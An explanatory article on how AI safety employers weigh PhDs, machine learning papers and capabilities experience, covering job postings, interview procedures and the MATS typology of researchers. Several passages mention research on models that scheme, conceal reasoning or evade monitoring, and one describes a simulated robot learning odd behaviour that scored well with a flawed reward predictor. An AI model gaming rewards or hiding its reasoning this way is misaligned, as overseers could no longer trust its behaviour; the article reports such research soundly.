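# How AI safety employers weigh machine learning publications and industry experience

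## Employers, roles and the stages of hiring

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing severe harm, including harm from systems that act against their developers' intentions. Nonprofits, government bodies and the companies that build the most capable models employ people to do this work. Many applicants come from mainstream machine learning. A typical one has a PhD and several papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the field's leading peer-reviewed conferences. Some have also held a capabilities job, meaning one whose purpose is to make AI models more capable or to build products on them. Because none of this work was aimed at making AI safe, it can be called a non-safety record.

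Employers disagree about how much such a record should count. Good papers are evidence that the applicant can design experiments and finish projects. They are weaker evidence that the applicant can tell which safety problems are worth working on, and they reveal little about why the applicant wants to change field. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, and its careers page, *We're hiring*, lists direct experience in safety topics among the things the company wants from researchers. Google DeepMind, in a 2026 hiring post for its safety team, is open to people without such experience but tells them to explain why they want to switch. Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that it cares what applicants can do and not where they learned it. These sources show what employers say they look for, but there is little public evidence about whom they choose.

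### Three kinds of employer

The safety teams of frontier labs work inside the companies that train the most capable models. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, is one example, and Anthropic's safety researchers are another. Staff on Shah's team can study frontier models with knowledge of how the company made them and with large amounts of computing power, which outsiders mostly lack. The price is that they have to work in the company's own software. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues of MATS, a programme in which newcomers do safety research under a mentor, reported that virtually every role at these labs has a very high bar for software development, because many developers would founder in a codebase of that size. The need seems to have grown since. Robert Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours,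 summarising an interview with Shah, wrote of rising demand for software engineering relative to machine learning research, though research taste still matters. (Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions, scope them well and set priorities without constant guidance.)

Safety nonprofits such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research are usually much smaller, and many grew up around one founder's research ideas. FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* posting is for people who can take over and speed up existing research agendas, and who can also test new directions where progress is hard to measure. Testing new directions takes more independent judgement, and a list of publications is less direct evidence of that judgement.

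Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do autonomously and studies how well they can evade monitoring, according to METR's *Careers*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body. Another evaluator, Apollo Research (2026), announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and would set up a separate team to build safety products. Evaluators need people who can turn a vague worry about a model into a measurement that others will trust, and who can build the software to run it. In one technical posting, AISI lists work on alignment or control (methods for keeping a model safe even if its aims are bad) alongside extensive experience of writing production-quality code.

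### Titles, leads and contributors

Traditionally, a research scientist proposes questions and designs experiments, while a research engineer builds the software and runs the experiments at scale. The title "member of technical staff" covers both. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team recruited for separate scientist and engineer roles. A year later the team described one role, member of technical staff, whose holders lean towards either science or engineering, although a July 2026 posting for the team still used the title of research engineer. METR has gone further and merged its applications for engineers, scientists and leaders of research streams into one posting, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*.

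Anthropic explained the shared title in *Join the team making AI safe*, an older version of its careers page. It said that large models had removed the boundary between engineering and research. But applicants still fell into two groups by experience, so Anthropic kept its interviews tailored to each and advised engineers to apply as engineers because they would perform better. An applicant with a strong publication record may therefore have the same title as a former software engineer after quite different interviews.

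How an employer judges a record depends on whether it wants a research lead or a research contributor. A lead generates and selects research ideas and decides how to respond to results, while a contributor mainly carries out research that others have proposed. Shah's *FAQ* (2021) makes much the same distinction, but calls contributors "helpers" and ties lead roles more to research taste and helper roles more to research skill. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* advises that a strong software engineer could apply for contributor roles on empirical projects right away, even without a background in machine learning, whereas someone who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD programme would be on track to become a lead.

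A publication list often doesn't show whether an applicant has led research or contributed to someone else's project. A conference paper's first author may have conceived the project or may have skillfully carried out a supervisor's idea. Either can suit an employer hiring a contributor, but an employer hiring a lead needs to know which it was and can seldom tell from the paper alone.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

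The 2024 MATS report classifies researchers more finely, and people in the field still use its terms. In the winter and spring of that year, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for between 30 minutes and two hours each. The interviews were anonymous, and yams and colleagues summarised them as a consensus without attributing views to any person or employer, so readers cannot check how widely a given opinion was held. They sorted researchers into three types but warned that experienced people often fit more than one.

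Iterators run experiments on existing research agendas, learn from the results and quickly run more. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS and a co-author of the report, told Jacob Haimes about eighteen months later on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that Iterators have strong research taste and form original hypotheses, but work within an established paradigm. He rejected the idea, raised by Haimes, that they merely execute tasks. As an example, he cited his own doctoral work in quantum physics, in which he tested existing theories in new ways without trying to found a new branch of the subject.

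Connectors create new agendas. They join theory to experiment and use their own models of the problem to choose what to test. One example, according to yams and colleagues, is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. When Kidd asked Shlegeris how he would produce more people like himself, he said he would have them read game theory textbooks, evolutionary biology, history and psychology, which is quite different from the usual training of a machine learning researcher. Amplifiers manage people and projects and communicate the work. They know enough to follow the research, and Kidd compares them to technical programme managers in the software industry.

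The interviewees' needs in early 2024 differed by type of organisation:

| Type of organisation | Stated priority, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators over Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 full-time staff | Iterators over machine learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 full-time staff | Amplifiers over Iterators |
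| Independent research | Iterators over Connectors |

The labs had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine learning background to clear it. Small organisations also wanted Iterators, though not necessarily with long experience. Organisations began to run short of managers as they approached twenty staff. Some that were looking for an Amplifier at this stage had noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be less willing to compromise, so they put collaborative skills first. For independent researchers, yams and colleagues partly inferred the ranking from funders, who said they would rather see proposals in a few promising directions than in many speculative new ones.

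Demand for Connectors was low because most small organisations already had one in their founder, and a founder with more ideas than staff has little reason to hire someone to supply more. This low demand reflects vacancies at existing employers, and the field as a whole may still badly need new agendas. The ranking also dates from 2024, and even then the interviewees disagreed about future needs. When MATS interviewed employers again in late 2025, a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experimental work.

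The classification matters for a published researcher with no safety work because each type shows ability through different evidence. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators have almost always proved themselves in other fields before they enter AI safety. They also suggest that if two postdocs have spent equally long in academia, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of the same quality is the better Iterator. They offer no data on later performance to support this rule, so it is best read as a description of how selectors think. They add that someone hired as an Iterator from outside the field can still need six months or more to learn the subject.

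None of this applies to Connectors. Most interviewees thought the reliable way to identify one was through extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. According to yams and colleagues, people get better at reasoning about AI safety only by doing a lot of it. For Amplifiers, management experience is a stronger sign than papers. So the same publication list can be almost decisive for one vacancy and nearly irrelevant to another at the same organisation.

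### From the CV to the offer

Hiring procedures differ but share many of the same steps, and most begin with a CV and some short written answers. Google DeepMind's safety team asks for one paragraph on why the applicant would fit and one on why they want the job, because it finds mission alignment especially hard to judge from a CV. Mission alignment here means that the applicant accepts the employer's reasons for working on AI risk. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reverses the usual order by making a first selection from anonymised answers before looking at any CV, according to its *Our Hiring Process*.

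Interviews follow, typically a short screening call and then several longer conversations about technical skill, research and motivation. At Google DeepMind, fairly few candidates reach a round of about four interviews, and very few go on to team-matching meetings. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. AISI holds two to four interviews for technical roles, including one with its leadership.

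Many employers also set a work test, a task that resembles the job. Apollo Research's takes two to two and a half hours and comes before the main interviews. Epoch AI's takes five to ten hours, and its graders do not know whose work they are reading. METR evaluates research candidates "primarily through work tests". A work trial is a longer test in which the applicant does realistic work for the employer before the hiring decision. METR's now typically lasts about two days and takes place in person, although an older METR page describes a trial period of a few weeks.

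Employers may check references at almost any stage of hiring. Anthropic checks them at the start, together with the application, for its Fellows Program, which funds and mentors people for several months of research. A referee who supervised the applicant can say who had the ideas behind a paper, which the author list doesn't show.

Employers can use an applicant's non-safety record in three ways during hiring. First, it can meet a formal requirement. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years of software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research but lists safety research experience only as preferred, so three years in a capabilities job would apparently be enough. Second, the record can be a reason to interview one qualified applicant ahead of another. Third, it can be evidence for the final decision,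 for example when an interviewer asks why the applicant chose a question or abandoned an approach. An employer may rely heavily on papers when choosing whom to interview but hardly at all when making the final decision, once it has seen the applicant work.

Much of the disagreement about publications and industry experience comes from confusing three questions: whether an applicant's record leads to an interview, whether it leads to an offer, and whether it predicts good safety research. An applicant deciding whether to write another conference paper cares mostly about the first two, while an employer should care most about the third.

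Anthropic reports that about half of its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no prior machine learning experience, so it does not require either for all technical staff. Judging whether a PhD improves an applicant's chances would also require knowing how many people with and without one applied. The figures also don't show who does better work after joining. To learn that, an employer would have to compare the later research of people who arrived with different records, and it rarely sees what became of the applicants it turned away.

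## What job postings and selection procedures ask for

Because employers disclose so little about whom they hire, job postings are the fullest public record of what they want. Many employers, however, present their criteria as signs that someone might suit the role, not as requirements, and several urge people who don't meet all of them to apply anyway. Employers may also be much stricter in practice than their postings suggest. If a hundred applicants meet the stated criteria for one vacancy, the employer has to choose among them using criteria that aren't in the posting.

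Employers name different qualifications in their postings. Almost all want strong engineering skills, and very few insist on a PhD. They disagree most about whether to ask for papers at top conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and whether to require previous safety work.

### Frontier labs

Among the labs, OpenAI comes closest to setting a conventional academic requirement. In an undated posting, *Researcher, Alignment*, it looks for a PhD "or equivalent experience in research" in computer science, cognitive science or a similar field. The posting doesn't mention papers. OpenAI also wants strong engineering skills, especially in designing and optimising large machine learning systems, and a deep understanding of the science behind alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model follow human intentions. A newcomer to safety could in principle have acquired that understanding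 by reading. OpenAI says the role suits someone who can start from an ambiguous question about a model's behaviour, form a hypothesis, build and run the experiment, and decide what the evidence supports.

How much "or equivalent" helps applicants without a PhD depends on how OpenAI's screeners read it. They might accept two years of experiments on a product team, or they might expect something close to a doctorate, such as several years in an industrial research lab and published papers. A recruiter with many CVs to read can also spot a PhD in seconds, whereas judging equivalence takes time and some knowledge of the field. The degree may therefore help more at the screening stage than the wording suggests, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without figures on how many applicants without a PhD get through.

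Among the technical staff Anthropic has hired, about half have PhDs and about half were new to machine learning. These figures cover all technical staff, and safety researchers are only part of that group. An infrastructure group of software engineers and a research group of people with PhDs could together produce the same averages. Anthropic also doesn't report how many people belong to both halves. Nearly all the people with PhDs might have come from machine learning, or many might be physicists and biologists who had never trained a model. Anthropic's advice on CVs is more directly useful to applicants. The company suggests putting interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top.

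Individual teams at Anthropic ask for different things. In a 2025 call for staff, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards team asked for people with a strong machine learning background, "either applied or research", and said they needed no specific safety experience. The team builds classifiers, models that scan conversations with Claude for dangerous content such as help with biological weapons. The team's head called this a hard modelling task because legitimate security work can look almost the same as preparation for a cyberattack. A record outside safety would transfer because building an accurate classifier uses ordinary machine learning.

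The waiver doesn't extend to every safety role at the company. In early 2025 Anthropic also advertised for research engineers and scientists with some experience of empirical AI research and "some familiarity with technical AI safety research", which is a low requirement. Replies to the Safeguards call also show that people in the field don't value all safety work equally. One reader argued that most people able to do the job could do more good by working on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers never intended. The head of the team agreed that alignment work was very important but argued that his own team's work was useful too.

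In its 2026 call, Google DeepMind's safety team says it is not looking for one type of person. It mentions neither a degree nor papers, though people in the field have disputed whether the company's research scientists need a PhD in practice. It emphasises mission alignment, agency (starting things without being told to) and teamwork. It wants people who share its beliefs that artificial general intelligence might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to do something about it, though members disagree considerably about the best plan. Some roles depend more on engineering than on research experience, but even researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers.

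The team prefers to hire excellent people and then adapt its work to them, which helps explain why its criteria are so general. It acknowledges that it has less freedom to do this than before because it has taken on more ongoing duties. Individual vacancies can be more specific. The team's research engineer posting requires three years of technical work, which a strong applicant who fits the general call might lack.

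### Evaluators

METR's wording has changed more than any other evaluator's. In an undated posting from about 2024, when its technical team had about twelve people, METR asked for either a "strong ML publication record" or several years of work on challenging problems in machine learning engineering or research. Applicants could therefore qualify with experience in a capabilities job instead of papers, and METR didn't mention safety experience. In another early posting, for research scientists, METR formally required only a major role in at least one machine learning project, and counted work at a frontier lab as a bonus.

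By November 2025, METR's job posting *(Senior) RE/RS* was inviting applications from researchers, engineers and startup founders. Applicants had to be able to write at least a quick script to analyse data, and to understand and criticise a research proposal. The ability to write a great paper was a bonus.

METR's March 2026 posting for the merged research role went further and described skills instead of credentials. METR wanted people who reliably notice "important but subtle methodological limitations" and can turn a confusing question into a useful result. It also wanted people who can write great papers, but it didn't ask how many they had published or where. This fits METR's reliance on work tests.

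The change is not good evidence of METR's view of publications, though, because the vacancies changed too. By June, according to METR (2026), the merged role was mainly for a team that runs evaluations on the latest models, and the organisation had removed the research science skills from the posting. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, from that summer, requires software engineering, speed and attention to detail, and lists research taste as nice to have. An organisation that needs to run many evaluations quickly will care less about papers, even if it considers them good evidence of research ability.

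METR's most demanding experience requirements are for work outside machine learning. *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, a posting from August 2026, is for a job that involves spending weeks inside frontier labs investigating incidents. Candidates must have investigated severe security incidents from beginning to end, but experience with incidents involving AI agents is optional. For an infrastructure engineer, METR wants at least eight years of professional work with cloud systems and treats familiarity with AI safety as a bonus.

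Two teams at the UK AI Security Institute that recruited within three months of each other had quite different criteria. One posting, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, with a deadline of 31 March 2026, was for a team that searches frontier models for misalignment. It required at least one substantial research project in AI safety, security or alignment, including experiments on frontier language models, and at least a year of professional Python programming. It listed first-author papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR as "highly desirable". An unpublished alignment project could therefore meet the research requirement, while five first-author papers on image generation would not.

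The AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team was more open to outsiders. It studies whether evaluations remain reliable when models can recognise a test or conceal their reasoning. In its posting *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, with a deadline of 7 June 2026, the team sought either expertise in technical AI safety or broader experience of research and development on frontier language models, which would cover many capabilities jobs. It required a record of relevant, high-quality work but accepted blog posts and other public contributions as well as papers. Someone leaving a capabilities job may find it harder to show public work, since companies keep much of their best work confidential. The team also required its scientists to have research taste and be able to find holes in safety claims, both of which are hard to show on a CV. It counted previous mentorship in a fellowship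 such as MATS as a useful signal.

Apollo Research waives credentials more explicitly than any other evaluator. In *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), which had an October deadline, it required neither a formal background nor industry experience and welcomed self-taught applicants. But it wanted experience of empirical research related to evaluations, control and scheming, in which a model hides that its aims differ from its developers'. Applicants could have done this research at a university, at a company or independently.

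Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, a newer posting, keeps the waiver and loosens the requirement. Apollo expects a successful candidate to excel in one or more of six areas, which include conceptual insight about scheming and hands-on experience of training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That experience includes dealing with hardware failures and unstable training runs. People are likely to gain it in capabilities jobs, so the newer posting lets them qualify without earlier research into scheming.

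### Safety nonprofits

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, relies more on publications than the other nonprofits do. CAIS looks for at least one co-authored paper at a top machine learning conference, according to its *Research Engineer* posting, which a job board copied in July 2026. It considers workshop papers, which usually go through lighter review, but strongly prefers full conference papers and typically gives less weight to journals such as those of IEEE or Springer Nature. Meaningful research contributions at a leading AI lab can replace the paper. People with mainly theoretical backgrounds are generally not a strong fit because CAIS puts so much weight on empirical research.

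The academic criteria are stricter for more senior staff. *Senior Research Scientist* (April 2026), a posting from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is for someone with a PhD, at least five years of research experience and many first-author papers at top venues. CAIS doesn't list experience in safety research as a criterion, although the job consists of safety research. In 2024, CAIS already wanted an engineer who had co-authored a paper at a top conference.

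CAIS uses these criteria because its senior scientists are supposed to lead the writing of papers and get them submitted to top conferences, and people who have done this before know how. FAR.AI publishes at the same conferences, but in *Research Lead* (2026), posted in April, it says that it judges success by whether AI labs and governments change how they act, and that publications "are useful but aren't the measure".

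FAR.AI requires neither a PhD nor a set number of years for this role, and the applicant's research record can be in mathematics or physics. But applicants must already have engaged seriously with AI safety through research, employment or sustained independent work. By contrast, the organisation's *Research Scientist* posting, still current in August 2026, lists a PhD or several years of research experience, a senior role in machine learning projects and new ideas about alignment, but not previous safety work. The difference makes sense because only the lead needs a view from the start on which safety problems matter.

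Redwood Research has the shortest list of criteria. It wants a deep interest in AI safety, good communication and collaboration and, for technical roles, experience with machine learning and software engineering. According to Redwood's *Member of Technical Staff*, it needs engineers because staff run machine learning experiments on its own hardware and sometimes have to manage large numbers of isolated software environments so that many AI agents can work in parallel. 80,000 Hours' job board page *Redwood Research* lists the organisation as having at most ten employees and offering empirical researchers between $350,000 and $850,000 a year. With so few places and such high pay, Redwood must be selecting on much more than the listed criteria.

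### The criteria side by side

"Not required" in this table means that the employer explicitly waives the criterion, and "not mentioned" that the posting is silent about it.

| Employer and role | Date | PhD | Papers | Engineering or industry experience | Safety experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | Undated | Replaceable by equivalent research experience | Not mentioned | Strong engineering wanted | Deep understanding of alignment techniques wanted |
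| Anthropic, Safeguards | 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Strong machine learning background, applied or research | Not required |
| Google DeepMind, safety team | 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Engineering skill required | Replaceable by an explanation of the switch |
| METR, merged research role | March 2026 | Not mentioned | Ability to write them wanted | Experience of carrying out research wanted | Not mentioned |
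| METR, evaluation execution | Summer 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Strong engineering required | Not mentioned |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Red Team | March 2026 | Not mentioned | Preferred, ideally as first author | One year of professional programming required | One project in safety, security or alignment required |
| AI Security Institute, Model Transparency | June 2026 | Not mentioned | Replaceable by other public work | Research code or production software, depending on role | Replaceable by work on frontier language models |
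| Apollo Research, evaluations | October 2025 | Not required | Not mentioned | Industry experience not required; software skills wanted | Related empirical research required |
| Apollo Research, science of scheming | Newer, undated | Not required | Not mentioned | Industry experience not required | One of several possible strengths |
| Center for AI Safety, research engineer | July 2026 | PhD student or researcher; flexible for strong publications | One top-venue paper, replaceable by research at a leading lab | Able to run and debug experiments | Preferred |
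| Center for AI Safety, senior scientist | April 2026 | Wanted, plus five years of research | Many first-author papers wanted | Extensive experience of large training jobs | Not mentioned |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | August 2026 | Replaceable by several years of research | Not mentioned | Senior part in machine learning projects | Not mentioned; alignment ideas welcome |
| FAR.AI, research lead | April 2026 | Not required | Preferred, in AI safety | Leadership experience wanted | Required |
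| Redwood Research, technical staff | Undated | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Machine learning and software skills required | Deep interest required |

Only CAIS's senior role asks for a PhD without accepting an alternative. CAIS is also the only employer in the table that makes top-venue papers a central criterion, and for its engineers it accepts research at a leading lab instead. Going by these stated criteria, an applicant from a capabilities job with no publications could apply to most of these employers.

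Lack of safety experience is the more common obstacle. It would count heavily against an applicant to the Alignment Red Team, to Apollo's 2025 evaluations role or to FAR.AI's lead role. These jobs involve looking for misalignment or choosing which safety problems to study, and both are hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. Teams that build classifiers or run established evaluations can use general technical skill sooner.

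Employers may care about criteria they don't list. METR doesn't list safety experience for its merged role, but it wants applicants who think about how a project fits its mission and whether a result will hold for future models. An applicant would find it hard to do this well without having read a lot about AI risk. A published researcher who meets every listed requirement may still do badly in an interview about what the research is for.

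### Google DeepMind's procedure

Google DeepMind's safety team has described its selection process in more detail than the other labs have, so readers can see where a track record outside safety might help.

Google DeepMind's selection process begins with the applicant's note on fit and motives. The team asks for simple, blunt language and accepts bullet points. It warns that a real person reads the notes and that jargon and empty phrases make this person sad. The note may matter more than the CV for a published researcher who has to explain a switch to safety. Asking for real reasons in plain words may make generic statements easier to spot, but Google DeepMind offers no evidence on how well its readers can tell sincere applicants from those who just write well.

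The team then screens the CVs and notes together. It asks applicants to highlight whatever directly shows the qualities it wants, so a long, unexplained publication list could be less persuasive than two projects that show initiative. Papers and well-known employers probably help applicants most at this stage. The team doesn't publish the weights it uses or the proportion of applicants who pass.

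Candidates who pass the previous stage have a short screening interview on a few things that matter to the team. Google DeepMind designed it so that practice helps little, and it includes no "leetcode", the puzzle-like programming exercises that software companies often use. Candidates whose main asset is a famous paper also gain little advantage in this interview.

Candidates then have about four further interviews, held remotely, on a range of topics. In all the engineering interviews, they may freely use coding agents, which are AI programs that write, run and correct code from instructions. The team cares mostly about how productive a person will be with strong agents, and it expects most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. The interviews must therefore reward skills such as breaking a problem into parts, giving clear instructions and noticing when the agent's answer is wrong.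 Fast, accurate programming by hand presumably matters less than it did, and the years in industry that used to be evidence of it presumably matter somewhat less too.

Other evaluators and labs may be moving the same way. The AI Security Institute required scientists and engineers on its Model Transparency team to be able to supervise AI agents and check the quality of the agents' work. Apollo Research maintains that strong software engineering still correlates with effective execution "even in an era of AI agents". The two positions are compatible, since a good engineer is more likely to notice an agent's mistakes.

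The last step at Google DeepMind is interviews to match the remaining candidates to teams. A specialised publication record might help again here by showing which project a person could join. A candidate's outlook may matter too, because the team prefers producing evidence to advocacy and concentrates on future systems much more capable than today's. It published this description partly to attract people enthusiastic about that approach. An accomplished safety researcher who wanted to campaign, or to fix the faults of current models, might therefore be a worse match than a newcomer who shared the team's priorities.

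### Tests, trials and portfolios elsewhere

Other employers also observe applicants at work, though for very different lengths of time. Anthropic uses live coding exercises in which candidates may look things up, and its interviewers ask about experience and motivation. Rejected applicants can reapply after twelve months, or sooner if their skills or experience have materially changed. A researcher who completes a substantial safety project would have a good case for reapplying early.

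Apollo Research follows its take-home test with three technical interviews based on tasks from the job and a final conversation with Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive. It advises candidates to prepare by building evaluations of language models, which also gives people from other fields some relevant experience. Apollo uses AI tools to help screen CVs, but a person looks at every one. METR may combine a code screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews and a trial, and it pays for the tests and the trial where visa rules allow. At the AI Security Institute, candidates face a technical assessment and a separate research interview, so they are assessed on both programming skill and research judgement.

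The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies little on CVs when hiring for theoretical work. Its theory applicants take a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, have a half-hour call about non-technical matters and then spend a day on site. The puzzles test reasoning directly, but they may be a weaker test of whether someone can choose a good question and work on it for a year.

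FAR.AI's selection procedure depends on the seniority of the role. Applicants for *Research Scientist* take a 72-minute programming assessment, have two interviews and then do up to a week of paid trial work. Applicants for *Research Lead* take no programming assessment. They submit a short statement of their research direction and two or three selected works, each with a note on their own contribution, which an author list would leave unclear. Those who advance write one or two pages on their agenda and how it would lead to real-world change.

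FAR.AI then holds a one-hour call and a research day of about three and a half hours, in which the candidate gives a talk to its research staff. A five-day paid trial and structured calls to referees follow. By the end, FAR.AI has seen the candidate propose research, defend it and carry some of it out. The whole procedure takes the candidate about fifty hours, mostly in the trial. Someone with a full-time capabilities job might have to take a week of annual leave for the trial, though FAR.AI is willing to discuss alternatives.

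## The case for a PhD and a machine learning publication record

Few current job postings require a PhD, but some prominent safety researchers have argued that the best people to hire have a PhD and a record of good machine learning research. They think that safety researchers mostly need to be able to do machine learning research, which takes years to learn, and that someone who can do it can learn the rest on the job.

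### Alignment as a machine learning problem

In 2018, Jan Leike was a research scientist on DeepMind's technical safety team, which was still small. In an interview that year, he recommended a machine learning PhD because the team most lacked people with that background (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). He said DeepMind would love to hire more of them and "just get them to work on AI safety". He denied that AI and AI safety were separate subjects, and said that anyone who could already do machine learning research should have all the skills needed for safety research because the problems and tools were the same.

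One of Leike's own projects shows what he meant. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is very hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip from each pair that looked more like a backflip. A neural network called a reward predictor learned to predict those choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the robot to earn high scores from the predictor. The project was a small step towards making machines pursue what people want, even when nobody can specify it in writing.

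The method's main weakness was also familiar in machine learning. If people stopped giving feedback while the robot was still learning, it began to move in ways the predictor had not been trained on. The predictor then gave confident but wrong scores, and in some runs the robot learned very odd behaviour that scored well. Machine learning researchers call it distributional shift when a model is given data unlike its training data. Someone who had studied this problem in image recognition would have had a head start.

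Leike allowed for some exceptions. He thought a PhD in logic would be better preparation for the theoretical research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. But he expected machine learning to account for much of the technical safety work within a few years. He also said that employers cared about the skills that usually came with the degree rather than the degree itself, and that people could get similar experience in other ways, such as a residency at Google Brain, then the company's other AI lab. Even so, he said, employers usually required a PhD for a researcher's job.

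He therefore advised people to become good at mainstream research first and switch to safety late in a PhD or after it. He thought many people hurried into safety research before they had the skills for it, and that those who tried early on to work independently tended not to succeed. An employer who agreed with him wouldn't hold a non-safety record against an applicant, because they would see it as the normal first stage of a safety career.

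The best argument for this view is that research skills take longer to learn than the basics of AI risk. Designing sound experiments, and recovering when they fail, can take most of a PhD to master. An outsider who can already do this needs much less time to learn about AI risk. The 2024 MATS report put it at six months or more for Iterators. Employers who can't find people with both should therefore hire for research skills and let new staff learn about AI risk after they join. However, Leike said that a PhD wasn't enough without an interest in safety, and that DeepMind was short of people who had the research background and were also excited about working on safety.

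OpenAI made the same case on a larger scale five years later, when Leike was its head of alignment. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans within four years. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a vast scale.

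OpenAI called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and said that great machine learning experts would be critical to solving it, even if they weren't yet working on alignment. It told people who had been successful in machine learning that this was the time to switch. OpenAI planned to develop a training method that would work at scale, check the resulting model, and run a stress test by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them. All three steps involve training and probing large models, which many machine learning researchers already did for a living, so the plan made them attractive candidates.

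The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. The team broke up over priorities and resources, so its end isn't evidence for or against the people it recruited. OpenAI never published how many outsiders answered its appeal or how their work compared with that of colleagues from alignment research.

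### Gleave's argument for the PhD

Leike assumed that a PhD teaches research skill. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, tried to explain how in a 2024 essay with Ortega and McGowan that mainly reflects Gleave's own opinions. The essay is careers advice for people who want to become research leads, but it also describes what an employer gets when it hires someone with a good PhD.

Gleave argues that few people in AI safety can develop a compelling new research agenda, and that those few speed up the field by giving others something worth working on. To acquire this ability, researchers have to work on many projects and find out which ideas succeed, rather than simply try to be an "ideas person". Being a fast engineer helps because it lets researchers test more ideas, but they still have to learn from the results.

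Gleave next argues that PhD students can get frequent feedback on their ideas. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced researcher can often tell at once whether it is promising. Over five years, a student who proposes an idea every week could get more than two hundred verdicts, while someone who learns only from finished projects would get about ten. Students also hear the reasons behind each verdict, and Gleave advises them to learn to predict the judgement of as many good researchers as they can. Eventually they will disagree with their supervisor, which he takes as a sign that they are on their way to becoming leads.

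A mentor's verdict is only a forecast, though, and students may pick up a supervisor's mistakes as readily as the supervisor's insights. Consulting many researchers, as Gleave advises, reduces this risk but can't remove it if they all share the assumptions of one academic field.

He then argues that a good PhD provides this feedback better than the alternatives. Professors in top departments have ten or more years of research experience and are comparable to senior team leads at the best industrial labs. They have a reason to help, because other academics judge them partly by their students' success. Students get three to five years of funding, which is enough time to try two or more risky agendas. The pressure to publish also teaches them to write for the wider machine learning community.

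The alternatives lack at least one of these things. Independent researchers usually have no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with one every other week, though he expects this to matter less where experiments give quick answers. Research contributors at industrial labs learn to carry out projects well, often faster than PhD students, but their managers tend to set the agenda. Safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas too, and many of their staff are too junior to be good mentors.

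Gleave concludes that a PhD is the best default for future leads, though not for most other roles. He advises people who want to become excellent contributors to join a strong team as research engineers. Even for future leads, he says, a job as a machine learning engineer at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. An employer who followed this reasoning would count a PhD heavily for a lead role and lightly for a contributor role, and would ask who supervised it in either case.

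Gleave estimates that becoming a lead takes about five years, so this route makes little sense for someone who expects AI to transform the world sooner than that. One reader of the essay wrote that people who expect such AI "within ten years" often plan as if it will arrive in the tenth year, when it might arrive in the first. Another replied that research needn't be useful in every possible future, and that if a PhD tripled the quality of someone's work, they could do better research in half the time. Although short timelines are a reason not to start a PhD, they are no reason for employers to pass over applicants who have finished one, because those applicants have already spent the years. One of the readers concluded that the field should recruit more people who already have PhDs.

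### The dispute over DeepMind's rule

Gleave supports his argument by observing that most research leads at industrial labs seem to have PhDs, but a company could produce the same pattern by giving only people with PhDs the chance to lead. Four well-known people in the field had argued about this in April 2022, using DeepMind as their example.

The argument began when someone asked online whether any safety labs would hire self-taught machine learning engineers. A few months earlier, Andy Jones of Anthropic had written in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that anyone who could make a substantial contribution to a major machine learning library should apply at once. One reply to the question named several labs that had hired self-taught engineers and added that DeepMind had a reputation for caring more about credentials.

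Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, didn't recognise this reputation. He said the company would be happy to hire self-taught people as research engineers, though probably not as research scientists, and that its interviews tested skills. He acknowledged that DeepMind had too many applicants to interview them all, so it might be rejecting some self-taught people before they could show what they knew. A recommendation from someone like him would get a self-taught applicant an interview.

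Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that, as he understood it, DeepMind didn't hire research scientists without PhDs and restricted its research engineers more than other labs did. Shah said this was basically right about scientists, although the formal requirement was a PhD "or equivalent practical experience". He disagreed about engineers and said he could name two in safety who were leading projects. People with PhDs led most projects, but he thought this was because they were usually better at it. He would expect the same result if he assigned roles purely on ability, and he expected the pattern to hold at OpenAI and Anthropic.

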